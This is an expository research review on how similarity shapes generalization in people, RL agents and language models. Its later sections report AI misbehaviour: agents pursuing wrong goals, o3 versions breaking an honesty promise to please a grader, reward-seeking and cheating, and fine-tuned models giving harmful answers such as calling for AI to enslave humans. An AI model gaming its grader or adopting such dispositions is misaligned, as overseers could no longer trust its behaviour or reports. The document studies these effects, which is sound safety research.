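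Models also use similarity, both within and beyond categories, when they judge whether a property of one thing applies to another. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, asked four models with two to nine billion parameters questions such as "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?" The made-up word kept the models from relying on known facts. The models correctly separated category members from non-members 79% to 90% of the time. How strongly they favored "yes" also correlated at 0.59 to 0.68 with a measure of similarity based on human odd-one-out choices. Neither category membership nor similarity is enough to explain the answers alone. On that measure, a bee is closer to the category of birds than a penguin is, so a model that used only similarity would extend a property of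 birds to bees before penguins.

A study from October 2026 shows how such groupings can form and how a prompt can change them. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, invented eight things with made-up names and properties, arranged in a family tree. Things on the same branch shared properties, but the text never named the branches. The researchers mixed sentences about these things into the ordinary training text of models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. One property appeared with only one thing, and they checked whether the model extended it to that thing's nearest relative:

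advantage = log P(new property | relative) − average log P(other single-thing properties | relative)

The other properties each belonged to one thing outside the pair. If the model gives the new property a probability of 0.02 for the relative and gives each of the other properties 0.005, the advantage is log 4, about 1.4. The models did extend the property along the tree, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text. The advantage was smaller in larger models trained on the same text. Sobotka and colleagues suspect that larger models memorize the individual facts quickly, so grouping them is less necessary. This is another reason not to assume that results from small models carry over to large ones, or that larger models always generalize more like people.

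The researchers then tested prompts that conflicted with what models had learned in training. Two models with a billion parameters had learned to group one invented thing with a second, but the prompt listed properties that grouped it with a third. As the prompt repeated these properties, the models came to extend a new property to the third thing more readily than to the second. Further training changed groupings less easily than the prompt did. Models that had already learned a conflicting grouping learned the new one more weakly than models that hadn't.

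That is a simple form of task-relative similarity, but the prompt supplied the new grouping fact by fact. People can switch between groupings they already know depending on the property, as with hawks, chickens and tigers. Han, Rodriguez, Sobotka and their colleagues all used meaningless properties, so their results don't show whether models make that switch. A direct test would give a strong model one fact about anatomy and one about feeding, and check whether its preference between the chicken and the tiger reverses.

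### Building context into the comparison

Another approach is to train a model to change its similarities. Born and colleagues did this for their task in which people judge images in relation to a central one. Their method has four steps:

1. An existing vision model turns the central image and the three others into lists of 768 numbers.
2. A learned adjustment, the same in every context, is applied to the three images to bring them closer to human judgments.
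3. A small network turns the central image's list into a table of numbers, *B*, which reduces each of the other lists to 16 or 32 numbers. The similarity of two images is the product of their shortened lists.
4. The more similar two of the images are, the more likely the model is to pick the remaining one as the odd one out.

In symbols, the similarity of images *i* and *j* in context *c* is

s(*i*, *j* | *c*) = (*B_c* *x_i*) · (*B_c* *x_j*)

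and the probability of picking the third image is proportional to e^s. For example, write size first and kind second, and let the orange be (0.7, 0.7), the baseball (0.7, −0.7) and the pumpkin (−0.7, 0.7). If the context changes nothing, the orange is equally similar to the other two, and the model picks the baseball or the pumpkin with a probability of 0.42 each. If the central image makes *B* drop kind and double the contribution of size, the orange and the baseball have a similarity of about 1, and the other two pairs have about −1. The probability of picking the pumpkin rises to 0.79.

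Born and colleagues trained the method on about a million sets of images and tested it on another 125,710, where guessing would score 33%. They used three vision models, each in its original form and in the version that Muttenthaler and colleagues had retrained on human judgments.

| Vision model | Unadjusted | Fixed adjustment | Adjustment for context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, original | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
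| DINOv2, retrained | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP, original | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP, retrained | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT, original | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ViT, retrained | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

The headline gain of up to 15% is a relative improvement over the fixed adjustment. For the retrained SigLIP, accuracy rose nine percentage points, from 59.5% to 68.5%. The other two retrained models also gained about nine points from context, so changing similarities with context still helped when the default similarities were more human-like.

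The data limit what these gains show. Only one person saw each display, so the method learned from some choices that other people would not have made. The researchers also assumed that the two images a person chose as most like the central one were more like each other than like the rejected image. But someone shown a red sports car might choose a red apple and a grey van, which have little in common. The context was always another image, so the method hasn't learned to respond to a purpose, such as packing a box, or to an instruction in words.

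### Context effects in training labels

People's sensitivity to context also affects the data that developers use to make models more human-like. Daggett, Del Sordo and colleagues (2026), in *Context Effects in Similarity Judgments Impact AI-Human Visual Representation Alignment*, had people rate the similarity of medical pathology images and household items, and varied the context of the rating task. They then trained vision models on the ratings, and the models' performance differed widely between contexts.

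Daggett and colleagues warn against treating the best-performing model as the most human-like. One context may make people's ratings more regular, and so easier to predict, without making them more like the ratings people would give the same images in other contexts. For example, pathologists might compare two tissue samples by colour when the other samples vary in colour, and by cell shape when they don't. A model trained on the colour-based ratings could then rely on colour where the pathologists would not.

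Developers can reduce this problem by recording which aspect people compared along with the rating, as Wang and colleagues did by naming an aspect for every choice. But a named aspect covers only part of the context. Tversky's participants judged the same faces differently when one of the other faces changed, even though the question stayed the same. To capture such effects, developers also have to record which other items people saw, and show the same items in more than one set.

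## Why agents learn the wrong goal when two cues agree in training

If the same two things are present every time an agent earns a reward, the reward doesn't show which one it was for, just as a similarity rating doesn't show what people compared. The agent's similarity structure then has to determine which one the agent pursues when the two no longer occur together.

In the founding experiment on this problem, a video-game agent kept running to the end of the level after Langosco and colleagues moved the coin it had been trained to collect. In the game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach the coin. It received 10 points for the coin and no other reward. A program generated the levels, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorizing a few of them, but in every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. The agent could therefore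 earn full reward by heading for either the coin or the end of the level.

When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see the coin would have, so it was responding to the coin at least a little.

Running to the end fits at least two wrong goals, moving right and reaching the wall. To tell them apart, the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

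However, the agent's *critic* had learned to value the wall. The critic estimates how much reward will follow, and its estimates guide the training of the *actor*, which chooses moves. Across 950 images, the critic gave much higher values to the end of a level than to other places, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Its estimate was highest when the agent stood just before the wall, yet the actor kept the agent running. The same rewards had produced two different wrong goals in one agent, so a single similarity structure for the whole agent can't explain the result.

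### The two cues in numbers

A small calculation shows how similarity could divide the credit between two cues. Suppose a learner estimates the value of a situation from two features, coin and wall, each of which is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Its representation scales the coin by 1 and the wall by 3:

value = *a* · coin + *b* · 3 · wall

Every training level has both features and is worth 1, so *a* + 3*b* must equal 1. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this. Kernel prediction uses the pair with the smallest norm, which here means the smallest *a*² + *b*². That pair is *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3, so the coin gets 0.1 of the credit and the wall gets 3 × 0.3 = 0.9.

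The same answer comes from the similarity scores. The kernel for two situations is

coin · coin′ + 9 · wall · wall′

A training level has a similarity of 10 to itself and 1 to a coin without a wall, so the learner assigns a value of 1/10 to the coin alone. The wall's scale is three times the coin's, but the wall gets nine times the credit because the kernel squares the scales.

More levels with both cues don't narrow down *a* and *b*, but one example of a coin alone, worth 1, forces *a* to be 1 and *b* to be 0.

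| Situation | Value after training with both cues | Value after adding a coin alone |
|---|---|---|
| Coin and wall | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Coin alone | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Wall alone | 0.9 | 0.0 |

The correction is exact whatever the scales are, but a learner that adjusts its weights in small steps may take a long time to reach it. Suppose the coin appears alone in 2% of the examples and both weights start at zero. The learning speeds are the eigenvalues of the matrix of average products of the scaled features, about 9.80 and 0.018. The learner quickly reaches a value of about 0.1 for the coin alone, then corrects it about 545 times more slowly. If the coin appears alone in 20% of the examples, the correction is only about 45 times slower than the first stage.

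The scales of 1 and 3 are invented. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic's values only after training, so their results can't show that the agent already gave the wall more weight. The calculation therefore shows only how mismatched similarity could produce a failure like CoinRun's.

### Which cues networks favour

Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn the wrong goal when that goal depends on simpler features, suits the network's inductive biases or gives more frequent feedback than the intended one. To test which of two visual features an agent would prefer, they trained it in a maze to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so it could not rely on position. The agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem.

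People might well have chosen the line, since even three-year-olds treat shape as the relevant similarity when someone names an object. But the agent's choice is wrong only if the designers wanted lines rather than yellow things. One pair of objects can't show that networks prefer colour in general, although the image classifiers that relied on texture also tended to neglect shape.

An agent can also learn to follow position rather than appearance. In another maze, the reward was a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner.

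*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes how such a preference can change during training. The cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. It then learned to head straight for the top left region, passing through the cheese if possible, and later to go directly to the cheese. Each new policy lost less reward than the one before but was, by the paper's estimate, more complex.

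This order resembles the two speeds in the calculation, and an agent whose training stopped at the middle stage would appear to have the corner as its goal. But similarity may not explain the order. Going to the corner doesn't depend on where the cheese is, so the agent may have learned it first because it was simpler.

Incentives explain more of the agent's behavior in Keys and Chests, another game that Langosco and colleagues used. The agent needed a key to open each chest and earned reward only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it could nearly always use another key. When the researchers tested it with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half of the keys were useless. This could happen even if keys did not resemble chests, because collecting keys had reliably led to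 reward. Similarity does help explain why the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display, as if they were keys in the maze.

An equation that George Price developed for evolutionary biology helps separate the two explanations. Ignoring changes that don't come from selection, it gives the change in a trait's average level as

change = Cov(fitness, trait) / average fitness

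*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses Price's equation to track traits that training selects in language models even though the reward doesn't target them. If we apply the equation to CoinRun with reward in place of fitness, getting the coin and reaching the end of the level have the same covariance with reward. Selection can explain why both traits become more common, but not why the agent favours one when the coin is no longer at the end. In Keys and Chests, the number of keys an agent collected limited how much reward it could earn, which is enough to explain why training favoured collecting them.

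### Training on more varied cases

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in the test levels. Larger shares helped more. The calculation suggests why a small share can be enough if training lasts long enough for the slow correction.

But the variation has to separate the right cues. The original training levels varied widely in layout and obstacles, which helped the agent learn to play well but didn't separate the coin from the end of the level. In the maze where the cheese had always been in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues also tried placing it at random within a region around that corner. Agents trained with a larger region did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. This is probably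 because an agent that heads for the corner loses little reward when the cheese is nearby.

Shah and colleagues found that the same remedy worked when the cues had agreed most of the time. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses a point each time a monster hits it. It can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster. The best policy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples when there are none.

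One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, so it gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the stage without monsters during training, and it behaved almost exactly like the agent trained on 200-step episodes.

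The agent in the short episodes had some evidence about the intended objective, since it earned points for apples and never for shields. But always preferring shields lowered its training score only slightly. It behaved as if a world without monsters were similar to one with them, and only experience of the difference corrected this.

In each of these cases, the researchers knew which cue to vary. Designers of a more complex system may not know that two cues coincide in training, as the coin and the wall did, until the system fails.

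### Keeping both goals open

Another remedy is for the system to find the ambiguity and ask about it. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried this on the same game with a proprietary algorithm called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). *Concept extrapolation* means safely extending the concepts a system learned in training to new environments.

The agent first trained with rewards on levels where the coin was at the end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, moving mainly right, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. It received no rewards on these levels, but the images included situations where getting to the right and getting the coin were different goals. ACE used the images and the training data to produce two candidate reward functions, one for each goal.

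The system could then show a person two images, one that scored highly under each candidate reward function, and ask which was correct. After this one-bit answer, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen function as its reward. The researchers also tried a "prudent" agent, which got no answer and pursued the average of the two candidates.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
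|---|---|
| Always moves right, with random jumps | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Prudent | 65.4% |
| Told which candidate is correct | 71.7% |

The first row matters because an agent that goes right will often hit the coin by accident. The standard agent's small advantage over that row probably came from avoiding monsters and getting stuck less often. The standard agent also kept jumping against the right-hand wall when the coin was behind it, whereas the agent with the correct candidate turned back.

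In the two-cue calculation, averaging the candidates would give the coin alone a value of 0.5 instead of 0.1. Asking a person raises that value to 1, as does the extra training example, but asking doesn't require the designers to foresee which cues will coincide.

The method still requires the algorithm to produce the intended objective as one of its candidates, and it needs unlabelled images on which the candidates disagree. The person must also be able to recognise the right goal from an image, which is easy for a coin but could be hard for an objective such as honesty. Armstrong and colleagues expect the method to extend to other cases of goal misgeneralization, but this experiment covered only one game with two candidates. Even the best agent missed the coin in 28% of the levels, although poor play could have caused some of those failures.

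### When the second cue is the grader's approval

For language models, one of the cues can be the approval of the *grader*, the automated process that scores a model's outputs during training. A model might learn to do what its developers intend or what it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both goals produce the same outputs.

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes this *reward-seeking* from *reward-hacking*, in which a model earns reward through actions its designers did not intend. A model is seeking reward without hacking it if it could cheat on a coding test but refrains because a grader would probably notice. It behaves as the developers wanted, but its reason for doing so may not hold when no grader is present.

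More varied training may not help here. In the two-cue calculation, the correction came from an example in which the coin was worth 1 without the wall. If the second cue is the grader's approval, no example can be worth 1 without it, because the grader decides what each example is worth. If the grader mistakenly rejects an intended action, the new example has a value of 0, which makes *a* = 0 and gives all the credit to approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument without the numbers, reasoning that training can't penalize the strategy of a model that correctly anticipates the grader, because the model scores well wherever it trains.

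Varied training could even make reward-seeking more common. One possible reason, given in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, is that training may reinforce a widely applicable pattern of thought in more situations. Such arguments have mostly been qualitative. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more common during reinforcement learning, which should make these arguments easier to compare and test.

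An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and it shows how similarity could enter into this. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those in which the model reasons about reward and those in which it doesn't:

expected reward = *p* · *s* + (1 − *p*) · *l*

Here *p* is the probability that the model reasons about reward, *s* is its average reward when it does, and *l* is its average reward when it relies on habits suited to that environment. If *s* is greater than *l*, training increases *p*. Training also improves the habits, which raises *l*, and if *l* reaches *s* early enough, training stops increasing *p*.

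Training in one environment also carries over to others, and in one version of the model the amount depends on how similar the environments are. Suppose 1,000 training updates are spread equally over 100 environments. A habit that doesn't carry over gets only ten updates in its own environment, while a strategy that carries over completely gets all 1,000. If half of the effect carries over, the strategy gets the equivalent of 10 + 990 × 0.5 = 505 updates. With only one environment, the habit and the strategy would both get 1,000.

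In the toy model's simulations, reward-seeking could win even from a very low starting probability, given enough environments. *Physics of RL* reports that the number needed rose as the starting probability fell, and that the relationship was nearly linear on a log-log plot. This result assumes that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as local habits do. The post warns against taking the details too seriously.

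Variety in training can favour good strategies as well as bad ones. A reader of the post pointed out that arithmetic probably generalizes well too, and it isn't reward-seeking. Doing what the developers intend also applies to every task, so variety alone doesn't favour seeking the grader's approval instead. The grader's mistakes do, because a model that seeks approval then gets more reward than one that does what the developers intend.

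### Evidence from language models

Højmark and colleagues needed to separate approval from intention, just as moving the coin had separated the coin from the wall. They didn't simply state the grader's preferences in a prompt, because a capable model may recognise this as a test. In one case, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

Researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on made-up documents that described opposite preferences. In one experiment, one copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty. The researchers did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

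| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. It is more informative than the separate rates, because both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents simply drew attention to honesty.

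A later version might also be better at learning from documents of any kind. The coding-style tests help rule this out. The researchers taught the models that, for example, users prefer one way of writing a loop and the grader prefers another. On average across 14 tests, the models sided with the grader more as training progressed, though the strength of the trend varied. When the documents described conflicting preferences between two other authorities, the models' responses changed comparatively little.

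Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. After OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was trained this way, its average shift towards the grader's preferences rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results show that reward-seeking grows as training continues, but they don't test the hypothesis about variety, which would require runs with the same amount of computation but different numbers of environments. The growth also isn't inevitable. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect.

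In the o3 experiments, two copies with the same reward history faced the same choice but behaved differently because they had different beliefs about what the grader wanted. Similarity between actions can't explain this difference. One could say that the copies compared the new task with old ones by the grader's approval, but that doesn't explain why approval mattered. It probably mattered because pursuing it had been rewarded in training.

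Similarity may still determine where reward-seeking appears. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might try to satisfy users in ordinary chat but reason about graders in tasks structured like its training environments. If so, it should follow the grader less as tasks become less like those environments. Researchers could check this by measuring how similar the tasks are to the training environments before they test the model.

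## Whether measured similarity predicts how fine-tuned language models generalize

If similarity determines how a model generalizes, researchers should be able to predict what fine-tuning will change by measuring similarity beforehand. Several studies from 2026 tried this, most of them on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general.

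### From insecure code to harmful advice

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026) describes the experiment that revealed the effect. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained security flaws, without comment or explanation. As they expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In some answers it said that AI should enslave humans, and in others it praised Nazi ideology.

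Another model scored the answers to eight such questions and rated 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers as misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a later model, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

Fine-tuning on the same insecure code caused no similar misalignment when the user in the training examples had asked for code with security flaws, for example for educational purposes. Fine-tuning on secure answers to the original requests did not cause it either. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the apparent intent behind the answers, since adding a flaw that nobody asked for looks malicious.

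The form of the question also affected how often models gave misaligned answers. In another experiment, GPT-4o learned to continue lists of numbers. A model instructed to be evil had written the training examples, which often included numbers such as 666. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers most often when the test questions had the same structure as these examples. Models fine-tuned on insecure code also gave more misaligned answers when they had to reply inside a Python template.

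Betley and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralization because the harmful behaviour is diffuse and doesn't serve any one goal. Emergent misalignment therefore provides direct evidence about how behaviour spreads from training examples to new cases, but only indirect evidence about how a system comes to pursue the wrong goal.

The behaviour that spreads doesn't have to be harmful. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley and others, December 2025) describes a broader pattern, in which narrow data can make a model answer as if it were living in the nineteenth century. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes a search for datasets with such effects on a small Qwen model. When the researchers fine-tuned five other Qwen and Llama models on each dataset, 72% of the datasets had the intended side effect on all five.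 Among the datasets meant to produce the nineteenth-century behaviour, 85% did so on all five.

If similarity is what makes the behaviour spread, this suggests that the models share a good deal of similarity structure. But the more surprising datasets transferred less often. Of the datasets whose side effects multiple-choice auditors had predicted correctly, 84% worked on all five models, compared with 53% of those that no auditor got right. The surprising datasets may rely more on associations specific to the first model.

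### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether similarity measured before fine-tuning predicts which prompts will draw harmful answers afterwards. They tested 12 combinations of model and dataset, drawn from six models with 14 to 32 billion parameters and four training datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports.

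The test prompts came from real conversations with chatbots. Li and colleagues sampled 2,000 and kept the 822 to which a small model gave a clearly harmful answer when told to be evil. This removed prompts that leave little room for harm. They then ran the original model, before any fine-tuning, on the training prompts and the test prompts, and recorded its activations at the last token of each. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The distance for each test prompt was

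distance = 1 − cos(*x*, *μ*)

where *x* is the list of activations for the test prompt and *μ* is the average over the training prompts. After fine-tuning, another model scored each answer for harm from 0 to 100.

Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers in all 12 combinations. The rank correlation between distance from the training data and harm averaged −0.73. It was only −0.07 for the original models' answers, so the pattern came from the fine-tuning.

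This is the kind of separate measurement that Goodman's argument calls for. But −0.73 makes the prediction look more precise than it is. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20, and correlated the groups' average scores. Averaging removes most of the variation between prompts. If a fraction *s* of the variance in individual scores depends on distance and the rest is independent noise, the correlation for groups of 20 is about

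√(*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/20))

With *s* = 0.05, this comes to 0.72. The ordinary, unranked correlation in the study averaged −0.72, which is the same size, so distance could have produced it while explaining only about 5% of the variation between individual prompts. Distance is therefore better for identifying broad groups of prompts at risk than for predicting the answer to a single prompt.

They also reported the best layer for each combination, which favours a strong result. This probably matters less, because the correlation was clearly negative in many layers. The choice of distance measure mattered more for the Gemma model fine-tuned on insecure code, where replacing the cosine with straight-line distance reversed the sign of the correlation. That model's activations all pointed in nearly the same direction but varied greatly in size, so straight-line distance mostly measured their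 size.

A harder problem is that some prompts are more open-ended than others. A request for advice allows many more harmful answers than a request to translate a sentence. For the three advice datasets, the more open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the training data, so distance may partly be a proxy for open-endedness. For insecure code, Li and colleagues found no strong link between the two, yet distance still predicted harm. Open-endedness therefore can't explain the whole result, though comparing equally open-ended prompts would be a better test.

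Distance between prompts also can't predict whether training will be harmful. Betley and colleagues' secure and insecure datasets contain the same 6,000 requests, so every test prompt is equally far from both, yet only the insecure answers made the models broadly misaligned. The answers determine what the change is, and distance can at most predict where it will appear.

### The same content in another format

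Li and colleagues then changed the format of the training data while trying to preserve its content. They rewrote bad medical advice as code. For example, a false rule about who may donate blood became a function that applied it. They also converted a dataset of unpopular tastes in art and music, which can also cause emergent misalignment, into code, and turned the insecure code into programming advice. Changing the format reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

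For the two datasets converted to code, the result fits the distance account, because the test questions were ordinary chat questions, which are farther from code than from advice. The result also complements the Python-template experiment, in which bringing the test questions closer to the training format increased misalignment.

The paper is less clear about the insecure code. It reports drops for every dataset, but also concludes that the advice format causes more misalignment than code. If turning insecure code into advice reduced the effect, that would count against the distance account, because the new format should bring the training data closer to the test questions.

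### Small changes that distance misses

Li and colleagues also tested whether distance predicts the effect of changes that don't alter a question's meaning. They paraphrased Betley and colleagues' eight questions or added a few random tokens to the end. The added tokens made a surprisingly large difference. Across the versions of a question, the average harm score varied by 51 to 74 points, depending on the model.

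Distance hardly predicted this variation. The table compares it with two other predictors. The *misalignment direction* is the average difference between a fine-tuned model's activations for harmful and harmless answers. The *fitted direction* comes from a regression that finds which direction in the original model's activations best predicts the fine-tuned model's harm scores on the 822 chatbot prompts. A useful predictor should correlate strongly with harm, negatively for distance and positively for the two directions.

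| Model and training data | Change to the question | Distance | Misalignment direction | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | Added tokens | −0.06 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | Paraphrase | −0.23 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Added tokens | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | −0.03 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
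| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Added tokens | −0.12 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

The fitted direction did best in every row. It works much like attention weights, which plain distance lacks. It shows that the original activations contain information about where harm will appear, but it can't be used to predict that harm before training, because fitting it requires first fine-tuning the model and scoring its answers.

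### Predicting individual questions

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, avoided the problem of grouped averages by predicting scores for individual questions. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and generated 50 or 100 answers to each question. They used the activations for each question before fine-tuning to predict how harmless the answers would be afterwards. The predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation on questions not used to fit the predictor.

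This result is better than distance seems likely to give for single prompts, but the method, like the fitted direction, had to learn from scores collected after fine-tuning. It also did not compare the questions with the training data, so it may have picked up general features of a question, such as how much room it leaves for harm. Consistent with this, a question's score after fine-tuning correlated at about 0.3 with its score from the pretrained model, which had no safety training.

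In a second analysis, Zhang and colleagues did compare the training prompts with the test questions. They found the main directions in which the training prompts' activations varied before fine-tuning, and measured how much of each test question's activations lay along those directions. When this overlap was greater, fine-tuning changed the question's activations in a way more similar to how it changed the training prompts'. For the last prompt token in a middle layer, overlap explained about 84% of the variation in how similar the changes were, while overlap with random directions explained 3%. In the last layer, overlap with the main directions explained only 26%.

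This supports the idea that inputs with similar representations change together. But the measured outcome was a change in activations, and the answers to two questions can differ in harmfulness even when their activations change in the same way.

Some of the harm may come from models forgetting earlier safety training rather than from the content of the bad examples. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted human answers to chemistry questions from a website. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too. Almost any further training may cause this forgetting, and similarity to bad examples would not explain that part of the harm.

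### A persona or a shared direction

Many researchers explain emergent misalignment by a structure the model already has. On the *persona* account, a language model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens a malicious one. On the *shared-direction* account, different harmful datasets push a model's activations in nearly the same direction, whatever the topic. The accounts overlap, since a model may encode a persona as a direction.

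*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a direction in the activations predicts and controls a behaviour from the claim that the model carries a disposition into contexts outside its training. Most of the experiments test the first claim.

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. To find the vector for a trait such as evil, researchers take a model's average activations when it shows the trait and subtract its average activations when it shows the opposite. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moves a model along the vector and how much of the trait the model then shows. They also proposed checking training data against these vectors to flag suspicious datasets before training.

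Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used sparse autoencoders to look for such structures in four open models. Fine-tuning on harmful data strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, and steering also returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

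Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) found evidence for a shared direction when they extracted misalignment directions from models fine-tuned on different datasets and measured cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) asked whether the shared direction comes from shared components. They fine-tuned three copies of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical, financial and sports advice. For each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the original model towards that copy's misalignment direction.

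Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. The researchers then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with the outputs the original model would have produced. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
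| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads contribute to the harmful answers, but more than half of the misalignment in the medical copy remained. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

### Objections to both accounts

Li and colleagues object that the shared direction seems to depend on a shared format. In an Olmo model, the misalignment direction for medical advice had a similarity of 0.77 with the direction for financial advice, but −0.04 with the direction for insecure code. In a Qwen model, the direction for medical advice had a similarity of 0.80 with the direction for unpopular tastes, but 0.46 with the direction for the same medical advice written as code.

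In the Olmo model fine-tuned on medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction from its activations reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the misalignment direction taken from the insecure-code version of the model raised them to 15.3%. If a single direction were behind all emergent misalignment, both removals should have reduced misaligned answers. The test covered one model, which had a low rate of misaligned answers to begin with, but the result is hard to reconcile with a universal direction.

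Haseeb and Tahir don't answer this objection, because all three of their datasets consist of advice. Their shared heads could reflect what harmful advice has in common. A test with insecure code, or with medical advice written as code, would show whether the same heads matter when the format changes.

The objection to personas is weaker. Li and colleagues reasoned that a model with an evil persona should be evil everywhere, so its harmfulness shouldn't depend on distance from the training data. They compared four models fine-tuned on insecure code with the same models prompted to be evil. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.75 after fine-tuning and −0.08 with the evil prompt. But the correlation with the evil prompt varied widely between models.

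| Model | After fine-tuning | With an evil prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | 0.69 |

In Olmo, harm depended on distance just as strongly with the prompt as after fine-tuning. Even if the correlations with the prompt were near zero in all four models, that would be evidence only against a persona that is either on or off. A prompt that tells a model to be evil applies equally to every question, whereas fine-tuning might create a persona that becomes more active as a question gets closer to the training data. Betley and colleagues' experiments with question formats suggest something like this.

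The training method may also explain some of the disagreement. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares full fine-tuning, which can change all of a model's parameters, with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. In Qwen2.5 models, LoRA moved representations towards a misalignment-persona direction, while full fine-tuning moved them away from it. Li and colleagues used full fine-tuning and Haseeb and Tahir used LoRA, so the two groups may have studied partly different effects. The paper also found that the persona is only partly shared between training datasets, a result intermediate between a universal direction and no common structure.

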